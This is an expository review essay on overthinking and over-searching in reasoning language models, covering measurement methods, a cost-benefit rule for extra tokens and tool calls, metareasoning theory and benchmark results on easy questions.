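# Overthinking on easy problems and over-searching in reasoning models: do they share a cause and a remedy?

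## Reasoning tokens, tool calls and what counts as too much

A large language model generates text one short piece at a time, adding each piece to the prompt before producing the next. Since 2024, several companies have trained such models to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were the first of these reasoning models to become widely known. Many reasoning models can also send requests to outside programs, typically a search engine or a Python interpreter. Both abilities help with hard problems but take time and money, and researchers keep finding that models use them when they don't help. A model may write several hundred words of reasoning about a simple addition problem, or run a series of searches for a fact that nobody can know yet. Researchers call the first overthinking and the second over-searching, and they have mostly studied the two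 separately.

### From tokens to an answer

Language models read and write text in pieces called tokens. OpenAI estimates that an English token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. *Don't Overthink It*, a survey by Yue, Du and colleagues (2025), divides a reasoning model's output into a reasoning process and a final answer. The tokens in the reasoning process are called reasoning tokens. OpenAI counts them separately from prompt and answer tokens, according to its developer guide *Reasoning models*, and they do not appear in the answer users see.

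A model generates reasoning tokens the same way as any others, with each token depending on all the text before it. Later steps can therefore use earlier results, including mistaken ones. Sometimes the model writes "wait" or "alternatively" and tries a different approach. The reasoning ends when the model generates a marker that closes the chain of thought, and unless there is a cap on length, the model alone determines when that happens. Experimenters can also insert the marker partway through to see what answer the model gives at that point, and several measurements of overthinking depend on this method.

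To call a tool, a model writes a request in a fixed format. The software running the model pauses generation, passes the request to the tool and adds the tool's output to the text, and the model then continues from there. In *MetaRAG* (2026), a training method for models that search, one pair of tags encloses each query and another encloses the search results. Older systems fetched documents once, before the model began to answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) uses the term agentic search for the newer arrangement, in which the model determines when and how to search and works the results into its reasoning. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, describe the model as choosing at every step between generating another token of text and making a structured call to a tool.

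Reasoning works with the evidence a model already has, while a search can bring in facts it lacks. *Before Agents Decide* (2026) gives the example of a puzzle cube behind a screen that displays one face at a time, where no reasoning about the visible face will reveal the stickers on the others. A Python interpreter is an intermediate case because it brings in no outside facts but does arithmetic more reliably than a chain of thought.

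### What the training rewards

Developers produce long reasoning largely through reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. The model attempts each question many times, and the attempts differ because it picks each token partly at random. A program rewards the attempts whose final answer matches the known one, and an update to the model then makes the text of those attempts more likely and the text of the others less likely. This process repeats over many questions. Because only the final answer is graded, training reinforces every step that preceded a right answer, including unnecessary ones such as a third check.

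In this plain form the reward is outcome-only, meaning that it depends on whether the final answer is right and not on how many tokens or tool calls the model used. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) points out that a needless call therefore brings no penalty as long as the answer is correct. A reward with a usage penalty subtracts something for each token or call. Tool calls can become more common under outcome-only training. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), a model trained on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver has to reach a target number by arithmetic on a few given numbers, went from an average of less than one working tool call per attempt to about one. Accuracy rose as well, so the added calls may have been useful, and the increase alone does not show that the model was calling tools too often.

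### Overthinking, over-searching, tool overuse

Overthinking is reasoning that continues after it has stopped improving the answer. The stock example comes from *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, in which Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked several models "what is the answer of 2 plus 3?" QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, produced thirteen solutions in a row, all of which gave 5. Its methods included counting objects, checking by subtraction and converting the numbers to binary.

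*The Danger of Overthinking* (2025) uses "overthinking" differently, to mean a model's excessive reliance on its own reasoning when it should be getting feedback from its environment. By this definition, a model that thinks at length and searches too little is overthinking, even if each line of thought did some good, and over-searching looks almost like the opposite fault. Readers of both literatures can easily mistake a finding about one kind of overthinking for a finding about the other.

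Over-searching is calling a search tool when the result cannot improve the answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with the question "Who will be the president of the United States in 2075?" A model without search replies that no one knows. With search and reasoning training, the model tries to find the answer, uses about two thousand tokens and may end with a guess.

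The 2075 question is unanswerable. Some unanswerable questions are about the unknown, while others rest on a false premise (how many eggs do tigers lay?) or leave out something the answer needs (what is the capital of Georgia, if the speaker may mean the country or the American state?). More thinking is pointless for 2 plus 3 because the model already has the answer, whereas searching is pointless for the 2075 question because nobody has it. A closer counterpart to the sum would be a search for a fact that the model can state correctly unaided, and *Search Wisely* (2025) uses the term over-search only for that case. It pairs over-search with under-search, the failure to look something up when the model needs to. Considering both is useful because a model that never searched would have no over-searching but couldn't answer questions about last week's news.

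Tool overuse is the same excess with any tool, including code. Zeng and colleagues divide it into redundant calls, for tasks the model could do itself, and irrelevant calls, to tools that have no bearing on the question. *SMART* (2025) gives examples of a model that runs Python to work out 30 × 40 / 2 "to ensure the accuracy of my calculation" and another that repeats the search "current richest person" after already getting results for it.

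Papers differ on whose abilities determine whether a tool call is unnecessary. Zeng and colleagues count a call as unnecessary if the model's own knowledge suffices. *Spurious Tool Use* has a second language model judge whether a competent model could answer without the tool, and it lists trivial arithmetic among the needless uses. If a small model regularly gets 30 × 40 / 2 wrong on its own, its call to the interpreter would be necessary by the first standard but unnecessary by the second. The first standard seems better for judging whether a model uses more reasoning or tool calls than it needs for a task. By the same standard, an easy question is one that the model at hand usually answers correctly without long reasoning or tools.

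### Three senses of "too much"

When someone complains that a model thought or searched too much, they may mean that the extra effort did not change this answer, that nobody could have expected it to, or that it made the answer worse. These claims need different kinds of evidence, and much confusion comes from treating a measurement of one as proof of another.

The first is the easiest to measure. Chen and colleagues treat every token after the first correct answer as inefficient. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, take chains of thought that ended correctly, cut them off at successive points, make the model answer each time and find the earliest cut that still gives the right answer. If a chain of twenty steps yields the right answer after step four, its redundancy is 1 − 4/20, or 80%. They distinguish whether the model generated a step in vain from whether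 it still needs that step to get the answer right, and their measure addresses the second question. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise marks the first sentence at which a correct answer can be verified, without assuming that everything after it is redundant.

The caution is warranted because all these measures use the answer key, which the model does not have. Suppose a model's first answer is right 90 times in 100, and a check that uses 200 tokens repairs half of the wrong answers and never spoils a right one. Over 100 questions, the check corrects five answers, so in hindsight the other 95 checks achieved nothing. A measure limited to chains with a correct ending would count the check as redundant in 90 cases out of 95. Yet accuracy has risen from 90% to 95%, and beforehand the five useful checks looked just like the rest.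 The same arithmetic applies to looking up a fact that the model remembers correctly nine times in ten. Hindsight therefore makes the first kind of excess look worse than it was, and the resulting figures are best read as upper limits on what a well-judged stop could save.

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) write in *Thinking Past the Answer* that nobody could deploy their ideal stopping point, because finding it requires the true answer. *ThinkBrake* (2025) measures the same kind of ideal on maths problems and tool-use tasks, and also describes it as resting on "hindsight knowledge".

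Checking a model's answer many times introduces a subtler form of hindsight. If an experimenter forces an answer after every line and keeps the earliest correct one, a lucky guess at line three counts as solving the problem. Caldarella and colleagues reasoned that such luck should be most common in multiple-choice questions, where a blind guess often succeeds. But models reached a correct answer and then lost it in only 11% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 24% of free-form ones. This weakens the worry but doesn't remove it, since the two groups pool different questions from several benchmarks. For search, Xie and colleagues avoid the problem by not judging single cases, where a model may be right for the wrong reasons or switch back and forth between answers as results come in. They call it over-searching when overall correctness across a set of questions levels off while the number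 of searches keeps growing.

The second sense of "too much" depends on what could have been known at the time. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) compares two probabilities at the same point in a chain, the probability that the model's answer would be correct if it stopped now and the probability that its answer will be correct if it continues. For example, two chains might each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, while the answer available now has a 75% chance of being right in the first and a 25% chance in the second. Stopping now would help the first chain and hurt the second, although a forecast of how they will end would be the same for both. A full decision rule also has to weigh the expected gain from continuing against the tokens and searches it would use.

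By this test, long deliberation over 2 plus 3 is excessive from the start, because the first answer is almost certainly right and more thinking would add almost nothing. Searching for who will be president in 2075 is also excessive, since no page could contain the answer. Searches for facts the model already knows are harder to judge. A model may correctly recall who was the richest person in the world as of its training data, but it can't tell by thinking alone whether someone else is now the richest. A search is still sensible in that case, even if it only confirms the name.

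The third sense of "too much" is harm, and the evidence on it conflicts. Caldarella and colleagues separate verbose overthinking, where the extra text doesn't change a correct answer, from harmful overthinking, where the model reaches the correct answer and then abandons it. In models that reason about images and text, stopping at the first correct point would have raised accuracy by nearly 10% on average. Zhou and colleagues found a much smaller potential gain in small models working on maths. They ran four fresh continuations from each of 379 points where a model with 1.5 billion parameters had a correct answer. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average, but at 348 of the 379 points all four continuations kept the correct answer. Perfect stopping would have raised accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points for that model and 2.5 for one with 7 billion parameters.

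Part of the gap may arise because Caldarella and colleagues checked after every line, while Zhou and colleagues checked every 512 tokens. But when Zhou and colleagues halved that interval to 256 tokens on a matched set of 240 chains, the number of lost answers rose only from five to seven. Differences in models and tasks probably explain more of the gap. Caldarella and colleagues trace many of the losses to misread images, which can't happen with text-only maths problems.

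Zhou and colleagues also show that accuracy among chains still running tends to fall as they get longer partly because easy problems finish early and leave the hard ones. This weakens a popular piece of evidence that long thinking spoils answers. In the 7-billion-parameter model, chains that kept going between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens improved by 20.0 points, while the loss of the finished chains lowered the average by 24.4 points. Search results usually do harm in a different way, by leading the model to answer a question it would otherwise have declined, as Xie and colleagues found on their benchmark.

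### One tendency or two, one remedy or two

The common-cause hypothesis holds that overthinking and over-searching come from one trained tendency to use more computation and evidence than a task needs. If so, the models and training methods that produce the most unnecessary thinking should also produce the most unnecessary searching, and whatever reduces one should also reduce the other. A second possibility is that they are separate habits with separate origins, in which case knowing how much a model overthinks would reveal little about how it searches. The substitution hypothesis holds that thinking and tool calls can replace each other, so a model that has to think less will search more, and a model without a search engine will think for longer.

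Whether overthinking and over-searching share a remedy is a separate question from whether they share a cause. Even if the same reward caused both, penalizing tokens alone might not reduce searching. An instruction to be brief might also reduce both even if their causes were different.

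## Theory: when another token or another search is worth its cost

A further step is worth taking if it raises the chance of a right answer enough to justify the resources it uses. Zeng and colleagues turn this idea into a rule for tool calls. With a few changes, the rule also covers further reasoning, so we can ask whether overthinking and over-searching violate it for the same reason.

### The rule for a tool call

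Zeng and colleagues reduce the decision to two options, in which the model either answers from what it already knows or calls a tool and then answers. A right answer earns a reward R and a wrong one earns nothing. Each option has a cost C, which may be measured in seconds, tokens or calls, and λ is the reward subtracted per unit of cost. An attempt is therefore worth R − λC if the answer is right and −λC if it is wrong.

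Nobody knows beforehand whether an answer will be right, so the comparison has to use averages. Let P₀ be the chance of a right answer without the tool and P₁ the chance with it, and let C₀ and C₁ be the two costs. The call is worth making when

R × P₁ − λ × C₁ > R × P₀ − λ × C₀

Moving the chances to one side and the costs to the other, then dividing by R, gives

P₁ − P₀ > (λ / R) × (C₁ − C₀)

The left side is the gain in the chance of being right from the extra token or search. The right side is the extra cost multiplied by the price, divided by the value of a right answer. The chances with and without the extra step are the model's true success rates over many attempts at the question, regardless of its own confidence.

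Suppose a model is right 97% of the time without a call and 97.01% of the time with one. The gain is 0.0001, so it takes 10,000 calls on average to produce one more right answer. At a price of zero, the call is still worth making. If a right answer is worth one dollar and the call is the only cost, the call is worth making only when its price is below a hundredth of a cent.

Zeng and colleagues used a much higher penalty in training. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, and each call took 0.05 off the reward for a right answer. With one call the average reward is 0.95 × P₁ − (1 − P₁), or 1.95 × P₁ − 1, and without a call it is 2 × P₀ − 1. The call therefore raises the average reward only if 1.95 × P₁ exceeds 2 × P₀. A model that is right 97% of the time without the call would need to reach about 99.5% with it, and above 97.5% even a perfect tool would not raise the average reward.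 A model that is right 20% of the time needs to reach only about 20.5%. Because the penalty applies only to right answers, it discourages calls most on the questions a model already finds easy.

### The same rule for another passage of thought

For reasoning, a model can answer now or write one more passage and then answer. The same inequality applies, with P₀ as the chance that the answer available now is right, P₁ as the chance after the passage, and the passage's tokens as the extra cost. Zhou and colleagues also compare stopping with continuing, but without a cost term.

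The gain has two parts, because more work can repair a wrong answer or spoil a right one. If p is the chance that the current answer is right, r the share of wrong answers that the extra work repairs and s the share of right answers that it spoils, the gain is

(1 − p) × r − p × s

A check that repairs half of all wrong answers (r = 0.5) and spoils 2 in 100 right ones (s = 0.02) would add about 34 percentage points of accuracy on hard questions that the model gets right 30% of the time. On easy questions that it gets right 97% of the time, the check would repair 1.5% of all answers and spoil 1.9%, so accuracy would fall slightly. The formula also applies to a search, where r depends on how often the results contain the missing fact and s on how often they mislead.

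Some of the assumptions behind the rule for tool calls also hold for thinking. The reward still depends only on whether the answer is right, and the penalties for using more tokens or searches still add up. A constant penalty per token or search fits less well, because each new token or search result lengthens the text the model has to process.

The source of the gain from searching doesn't carry over to reasoning. Reasoning brings in no new facts, so on a question about last week's news P₁ equals P₀ however long the model thinks, while a single search might raise the chance of a correct answer from almost nothing to 90%. The choice between two options doesn't carry over either, because Zeng and colleagues treat answering from memory as a single act, while a chain of thought offers hundreds of places to stop. A passage of reasoning may also matter only because of what the model writes after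 it.

### Rational metareasoning

An older theory covers this kind of repeated decision. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, used it to choose which positions a game-playing program should examine. *Selecting Computations* (2012) separates the object-level decision, which action to take in the world, from the metalevel decision, which computations to do first. It traces the approach to Howard's 1966 work on the value of information and to Matheson, who noted in 1968 that decision theory could also be used to make the metalevel decision.

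Howard's theory assigns a value to reducing uncertainty before making a choice. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) contrasts the value of external information with that of internal information, which comes from thinking. Searching provides the first kind and reasoning provides the second, so one theory can measure the value of both.

*Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement in decision quality from doing it and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of all the computations involved. The agent should stop and act when no computation has positive value. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies this standard to language models. By this standard, QwQ's twelve further solutions to 2 plus 3 had negative value.

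The theory extends the rule for a single call by valuing each call on the assumption that the model continues in the best way afterward. Suppose a model has to say where the director of an obscure film was born, and it has a 10% chance of guessing right. A first search gives the director's name but leaves the chance at 10%. A second search, using the name, raises it to 90%. If each search carries a penalty of 0.05 of a right answer, the first has a value of −0.05 when judged alone, so a model that judged each search by its immediate gain would never start. The two searches together have a value of 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70.

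The full value of a computation is usually too hard to calculate. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) describes a common shortcut, the myopic value, which assumes that the agent will stop right after the next computation. Russell and Wefald showed that such a single-step assumption is "untenable in general", but their Othello program still beat a standard search method while examining far fewer positions. The shortcut can work well in practice, but it undervalues steps that prepare for later ones. Any measurement that forces an answer after each passage and counts the passages that left it unchanged has the same weakness, because some of those passages may have helped make a later correction possible.

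Deciding how much to think also uses resources that are then unavailable for solving the problem, as Horvitz (2021) points out in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, an early paper that went online much later. A model that writes 200 tokens about whether to look up a date may have used more resources than the search would have. A simple habit, such as always checking once, can therefore work better than carefully judging each question, even though it wastes effort on some of them.

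This is a reason to judge a policy over all the tasks it will meet. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* quotes Russell and Wefald's definition, under which an agent is bounded-optimal for a task environment if its program is the best solution its architecture allows. A program that is the best possible in one environment may do badly in another.

Researchers now apply the theory to thinking and tool use together. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), on agents that operate graphical software, applies one comparison of benefit and cost to reasoning, tool use, gathering evidence and checking results, since all add delay. It also notes that a tool can change the environment as well as return information. The rule of Zeng and colleagues leaves out the value of actions such as saving a file or pressing a button, because their reward covers only the final answer.

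### Why a model might spend too much

The simplest explanation is that training does not penalize computation. Under an outcome-only reward, λ is zero and the rule reduces to P₁ > P₀. Zeng and colleagues conclude that calling the tool is then the best policy even if the gain is only one in ten thousand. The same holds for a second or third check of an answer, so the missing penalty could produce both overthinking and tool overuse.

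However, training does not necessarily reach the best policy under a reward. It would take about 23 million attempts with the tool and as many without it for the gap between success rates of 97% and 97.01% to reach twice its standard error. The training method that Zeng and colleagues used also updates the model only on questions where some attempts in a group succeed and others fail. With 16 attempts at a 97% success rate, all 16 succeed about 61% of the time, and the model then learns nothing from the question. Without a penalty for extra steps, needless ones can survive on easy questions, but training on those questions hardly teaches them. The model learns to call tools and reason at length most strongly from questions where doing so makes a large difference.

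The lack of a penalty on calls also cannot explain calls that lower accuracy. With λ at zero, a call increases expected reward only if P₁ is greater than P₀, so a policy that maximized reward on every question would avoid any call that made a right answer less likely. Yet Zeng and colleagues found that many models did worse on easy maths questions when they had a Python tool. If the tool calls caused those losses, the missing penalty cannot be the only cause. Adding a penalty would discourage harmful calls too, so its success wouldn't prove that its absence caused the problem.

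A second possible cause is that the model misjudges its chances of being right without a call (P₀) and with one (P₁). Zeng and colleagues describe two such errors, underrating what the model knows and overrating what the tool will deliver. Suppose the true chances are 97% without a call and 92% with one, but the model estimates 80% and 99%. It expects the call to raise its chance by 19 points when the call actually lowers it by 5, and it would skip the call only if the penalty for calling exceeded 0.19 of a right answer.

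A model that underrates its own answers has reason both to check them again and to look them up, so this error could cause both overthinking and over-searching. Overrating the tool gives the model a reason only to call it, and might even shorten its reasoning. Zeng and colleagues infer misjudgement because the models did not call tools less often as their unaided accuracy rose. But a model that called tools by habit, without estimating its own knowledge, would produce the same pattern.

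Such a habit could come from training on hard tasks, where it helps on average. Suppose a call raises accuracy by 30 points on hard questions and lowers it by 5 on easy ones, and the model cannot tell them apart in advance. If nine in ten training questions are hard, always calling raises average accuracy by 26.5 points compared with never calling. If nine in ten of users' questions are easy, it lowers average accuracy by 1.5 points. This explanation accounts for harmful calls even when the resources they use are ignored. Zeng and colleagues' own reinforcement learning fits it, since they trained on competition problems and tested partly on grade-school word problems.

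The same argument applies to long reasoning learned on competition maths. But the two habits needn't arise together. Training on hard maths without tools encourages a model to write long chains of thought but gives it no practice at searching. Training on questions about obscure facts with a search engine may do the reverse.

### Reasoning and tools as alternatives

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, treat reasoning as a kind of tool. They call reflection an internal tool and a search engine an external one, and argue that using either is justified only as far as it reduces the remaining uncertainty. They conclude that an agent should use an external tool only when it cannot reliably finish the task by reasoning alone.

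In Wang and colleagues' framework, the model estimates its chance of solving the task unaided and, in the simplest policy, calls a tool if the estimate is below a threshold α. This matches the price rule when the tool is equally reliable on every question. If the tool always gives a 99% chance of a right answer, and a call is worthwhile only when it raises the model's chance by more than 2 points, the model should call whenever its unaided chance is below 97%, so α is 97%. The two rules differ when the tool cannot help. A model unsure who will be president in 2075 should search under the threshold rule but not under the price rule, because searching would not improve its answer. Wang and colleagues define their framework only for tasks that have a solution, which excludes the unanswerable questions that much of the evidence about over-searching comes from.

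Their main addition is to attribute both overthinking and "overacting", their word for excessive use of external tools, to miscalibrated decisions about where to resolve uncertainty. This is close to the common-cause hypothesis, but the same kind of error need not increase both thinking and tool use. Their diagram of possible failures includes a region where a model thinks too much and acts too little, as well as one where it does too much of both.

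They also propose that each task demands a minimum of "epistemic effort" from a given model, which the model can supply by reasoning or through tools. No successful policy can go below this minimum, so a policy already at it can only move effort between the two. The two kinds of effort are interchangeable on tasks the model could solve alone, while other tasks need at least some outside help. A model that uses more of both than it needs can cut both, so the proposition doesn't imply the substitution hypothesis for models above the minimum. Because the minimum is defined as the lowest total that any successful policy reaches, the proposition is true of every model and doesn't show how much effort a particular one wastes. The framework also gives no common unit for adding 500 tokens to two searches.

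Wang and colleagues argue that when a tool reliably supplies right answers, outcome-only training stops the model from getting better at those tasks on its own. The training rewards calling the tool, so the model gets little practice at reasoning unaided. If they are right, overuse could become harder to detect over time, because calls that were once unnecessary would become necessary for a model that never learned to do without them.

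*From Knowing to Acting* (2026) takes the two lines of work together to show that tool use is partly a problem of calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its ability. Its benchmark separates tasks that require tools, tasks the model can do from its own knowledge, and tasks that combine the two. The combined tasks make it hard to give a single verdict on a whole question, because one search may be necessary and several others unnecessary. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) objects that Wang and colleagues' criterion is conceptual and comes with no method for correcting a model's faulty decisions about tools.

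### What each hypothesis predicts

The three hypotheses make different predictions about tokens and calls, which the table sets out for easy questions.

| Hypothesis | Across models | During outcome-only training | After a fix aimed at only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Models with more excess reasoning also make more excess calls | Both rise together | The other falls too |
| Separate habits | Excess in one says little about excess in the other | Each rises only if the training tasks rewarded it | The other stays about the same |
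| Substitution | Models that call more think less | One rises as the other falls | The other rises |

The first column gives the weakest test. Harder questions call for more tokens and more search calls, so a comparison that mixes easy and hard questions will show the two rising together under any hypothesis. Each call also adds tokens, since the model has to write the request and reason about the result. And two companies may train for thoroughness in different ways, so that their models differ in both token use and search frequency for unrelated reasons.

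Evidence from training is better because it compares a model with itself, but tokens and tool calls may still rise together because the tasks reward both. The third column is the most informative if the fix acts on only one behaviour. Penalising tool calls but not tokens is therefore a cleaner test than an instruction to be brief, which applies to both.

Even that test can mislead. Suppose a model can solve a problem with either one call or 400 more tokens, and neither has been penalized. Once calls are penalized and tokens still aren't, the best policy is to think instead of calling. Token use rises, as the substitution hypothesis predicts, although both excesses may have come from the same lack of a penalty. Questions that need neither, such as 2 plus 3, avoid this problem because there is no work to move from the tool to the chain of thought, so substitution gives no reason for tokens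 to rise. If penalizing only calls also shortens the reasoning on such questions, that is evidence for one shared tendency, and if the reasoning stays as long as before, the two habits are probably separate.

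## Benchmark measurements of excess thinking on easy questions

Excess thinking is easiest to measure on questions like 2 plus 3, because the model has almost nothing to work out. Chen and colleagues published the first systematic counts in December 2024, and their paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. They tested QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, whose chains of thought anyone can read.

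### Thirteen solutions to one sum

Chen and colleagues define a solution as any part of a response that states an answer, and they used another language model, Llama-3.3-70B, to mark where each solution begins and ends. QwQ's response to 2 plus 3 contained 13 solutions and ran to 901 tokens, but it reached the correct answer after 39. Outcome efficiency is the number of tokens up to the first correct answer divided by the total, here 39/901, or 4.3%. Chen and colleagues average this fraction over all responses in a test set, counting any response that never reaches the correct answer as zero.

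Process efficiency measures the share of tokens in solutions that introduce a new strategy, regardless of correctness. GPT-4o sorted the 13 solutions into seven strategies, and only the first solution in each group counts as efficient. Those seven solutions contain 323 of the 901 tokens, so process efficiency is 35.8%. The measure counts variety whether or not it is useful, so thirteen different ways of adding 2 and 3 would have scored 100%.

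The two models then worked through three sets of maths problems. ASDIV has elementary-school word problems, GSM8K has slightly harder ones that a middle-school student should be able to solve, and MATH500 has high-school competition problems. The comparison model was Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a conventional model that writes one solution and stops.

| Test set | Model | Correct | Solutions | Tokens | Outcome efficiency | Process efficiency |
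|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDIV | Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 96.3% | 1.0 | 213 | 96.3% | 100% |
| ASDIV | QwQ-32B-Preview | 96.9% | 3.5 | 742 | 41.9% | 66.5% |
| ASDIV | DeepSeek-R1 | 97.1% | 4.5 | 845 | 45.9% | 64.3% |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 95.8% | 1.0 | 317 | 95.8% | 100% |
| GSM8K | QwQ-32B-Preview | 94.8% | 3.1 | 773 | 50.7% | 67.6% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 4.3 | 1,056 | 48.9% | 62.0% |
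| MATH500 | Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 86.8% | 1.0 | 593 | 86.8% | 100% |
| MATH500 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 93.0% | 3.2 | 2,408 | 52.3% | 71.2% |
| MATH500 | DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 4.3 | 2,704 | 51.0% | 66.2% |

On ASDIV, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 632 more tokens per question than Qwen2.5-Math and got 0.8 percentage points more right, or about 79,000 extra tokens for each extra right answer. On MATH500, the figure was about 22,000. These figures are rough because the two models differ in much besides reasoning length, but extra tokens clearly yielded less on the easier problems. On GSM8K, QwQ wrote more than twice as much as Qwen2.5-Math and scored a point lower.

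In more than 92% of responses that contained a correct answer anywhere, the first solution was already correct. That first solution usually took up less than 60% of the response. QwQ's first solutions on ASDIV averaged 287 tokens, longer than Qwen2.5-Math's entire response. Some of the excess therefore comes before the first answer. Outcome efficiency doesn't measure this part because it counts every token up to the first correct answer as efficient.

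Chen and colleagues also found that the models wrote more solutions for easier problems. On the two easiest levels of MATH500, QwQ averaged 3.7 solutions and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.6, compared with 3.0 and 3.9 on the two hardest. Total tokens still rose with difficulty because solutions to harder problems were longer. Checking again is most useful when the first answer is likely to be wrong, so a model that checked sensibly would write more solutions for harder problems. The extra solutions also added little variety. The second often repeats the first one's method, the third more often tries a new one, and new methods become rarer from the fourth on.

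The famous example and the average ASDIV problem each took hundreds of tokens, not thousands. DeepSeek-R1 barely passed a thousand on GSM8K. The figures above 2,000 in this study come from competition problems, many of which aren't easy.

### Where easy questions cost thousands of tokens

*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports token counts in the thousands on easy questions. To build the easy set, Llama-4-Maverick wrote questions with answers in 72 subject areas and then answered each question eight times. The benchmark includes only the 1,327 questions for which all eight answers matched the original, plus 133 problems from the two easiest levels of MATH. A typical question asks for the length in centimetres of a one-metre steel rod.

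These questions are easy for Llama-4-Maverick, but not necessarily for every model tested. Llama-4-Maverick also wrote, filtered and graded the general questions, so any error it makes every time would remain in the answer key.

Average thinking on this set ranged from 154 tokens for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 3,303 for Magistral-Small, from the French company Mistral. OpenAI's o3 averaged 235 tokens, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models averaged between 1,373 and 1,632. GPT-OSS-120B answered 97.1% of the questions correctly and Magistral-Small 95.7%, although Magistral-Small used about 21 times as many thinking tokens. Reasoning models evidently don't have to think at length on easy questions.

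Some models let users turn thinking off, so each can be compared with and without it. The last column below divides the thinking tokens by the gain in accuracy.

| Model | Correct, thinking off | Correct, thinking on | Thinking tokens | Tokens per extra right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.0% | 93.8% | 1,519 | about 32,000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.9% | 98.1% | 1,588 | about 72,000 |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.9% | 98.3% | 1,632 | about 117,000 |
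| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.4% | 99.3% | 706 | about 37,000 |

Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that thinking models overthink simple queries without improving performance. Their results are slightly more favorable to thinking than that, since every model in the table did better with it on. Whether the gain is worth the tokens depends on the value of a right answer, and few users would pay for 117,000 tokens to avoid one mistake on a simple question, such as the length of a steel rod.

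The main score for this half of the benchmark gives a right answer almost full credit if it took very little thinking and none if it took 1,000 thinking tokens or more. Magistral-Small scores 6.4 out of 100 despite its 95.7% accuracy. The score is useful for ranking models by how efficiently they use thinking tokens, but it depends on how heavily the researchers chose to penalize extra thinking.

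The models used many more tokens on questions with numerical answers than on others, even when the questions asked for simple facts. For four of the five models examined, the extra tokens did not improve accuracy. Adding irrelevant options to a multiple-choice question lengthened the thinking almost linearly, by about 42 tokens per option. The paper contradicts itself on whether maths or general questions lead to more excess thinking, but GPT-OSS-20B thought ten times as long on the simple maths questions as on the general ones. Aggarwal and colleagues suspect that training on maths has taught models to treat numbers as a sign of difficulty. That fits the idea that models learn to think at length on hard problems and carry the habit over to easy ones that look similar.

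For *THOUGHTTERMINATOR*, Pu, Saxon and colleagues (2025) wrote DUMB500 by hand, a set of 500 questions that people can answer without effort. It covers basic maths, casual conversation, elementary programming and small writing tasks. They compared average length with average score across thirteen models, five of them reasoning models. Models that wrote more scored no higher on the maths questions and lower in the other three areas.

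The negative result is weaker than it looks. GPT-4o graded the conversation and writing tasks on criteria that included conciseness, so long responses lost marks partly for their length. Programming questions avoid this problem because a program ran the code against test cases. The comparison is also between different models, and the more verbose ones may differ in general ability.

Pu and colleagues also report that QwQ-32B, the successor to QwQ-32B-Preview, wrote an average of 11,248 more tokens than the shortest correct response from any of their models. This average comes from MATH500, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles), not from trivial questions. The shortest correct response is also sometimes a lucky guess, particularly on GPQA, which is multiple-choice.

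Response length varies a good deal even for the same model and question. Chen and colleagues sampled ten responses from QwQ-32B-Preview to each of a set of maths problems and discarded the wrong ones. The shortest remaining responses averaged 1,051 tokens and the longest 2,259. The researchers used shorter responses like these to retrain the model.

### What the extra thinking buys

Most of these measurements concern mathematics. Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, tested 14 models on six datasets that covered mathematics as well as date arithmetic, logic puzzles, finding a fact in a long text and recalling facts from memory. They counted extra length as overthinking only on questions that the same model answered correctly with thinking off. This comes closer than the other designs to measuring waste on questions that are easy for the model being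 tested.

Thinking made responses to simple questions take five to twenty times as long. On simple reasoning tasks, it helped mainly models with fewer than 4 to 8 billion parameters, which have more to gain because they make more mistakes on such questions. For larger models, the gain mostly approached zero. On recall tasks, thinking helped almost not at all at any model size, because reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never learned.

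Thinking helped Qwen3-235B, the largest model, much less on the easiest problems than on harder ones. It raised accuracy from 97.4% to 100% on first-grade ASDIV problems, from 76.0% to 90.4% on fifth-grade ones, and from 74.8% to 91.5% on GSM8K, where responses grew from 118 words to 1,022. In Chen and colleagues' test, Llama-3.3-70B, a smaller conventional model, got 92.6% of GSM8K right with about 220 tokens. The two studies used different prompts and settings, but the comparison suggests that Qwen3-235B with thinking off often answered too briefly, and that a few more lines of ordinary working might have improved its accuracy as much as thinking did.

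Zhang and colleagues conclude that thinking is worthwhile only in a "narrow middle ground" between trivial tasks and tasks beyond the model's ability. Their results on date arithmetic support the lower boundary better than the upper one. Thinking raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy by 3.5 points at the easiest of five levels, 2.1 at the next, and 20, 33 and 37 at the three hardest. The model wrote about 27,000 extra words for each extra right answer at the second level, and about 8,200 at the fifth. Accuracy at the fifth level was still only 45%, so thinking had reached a limit, but it helped more there than on the easy questions.

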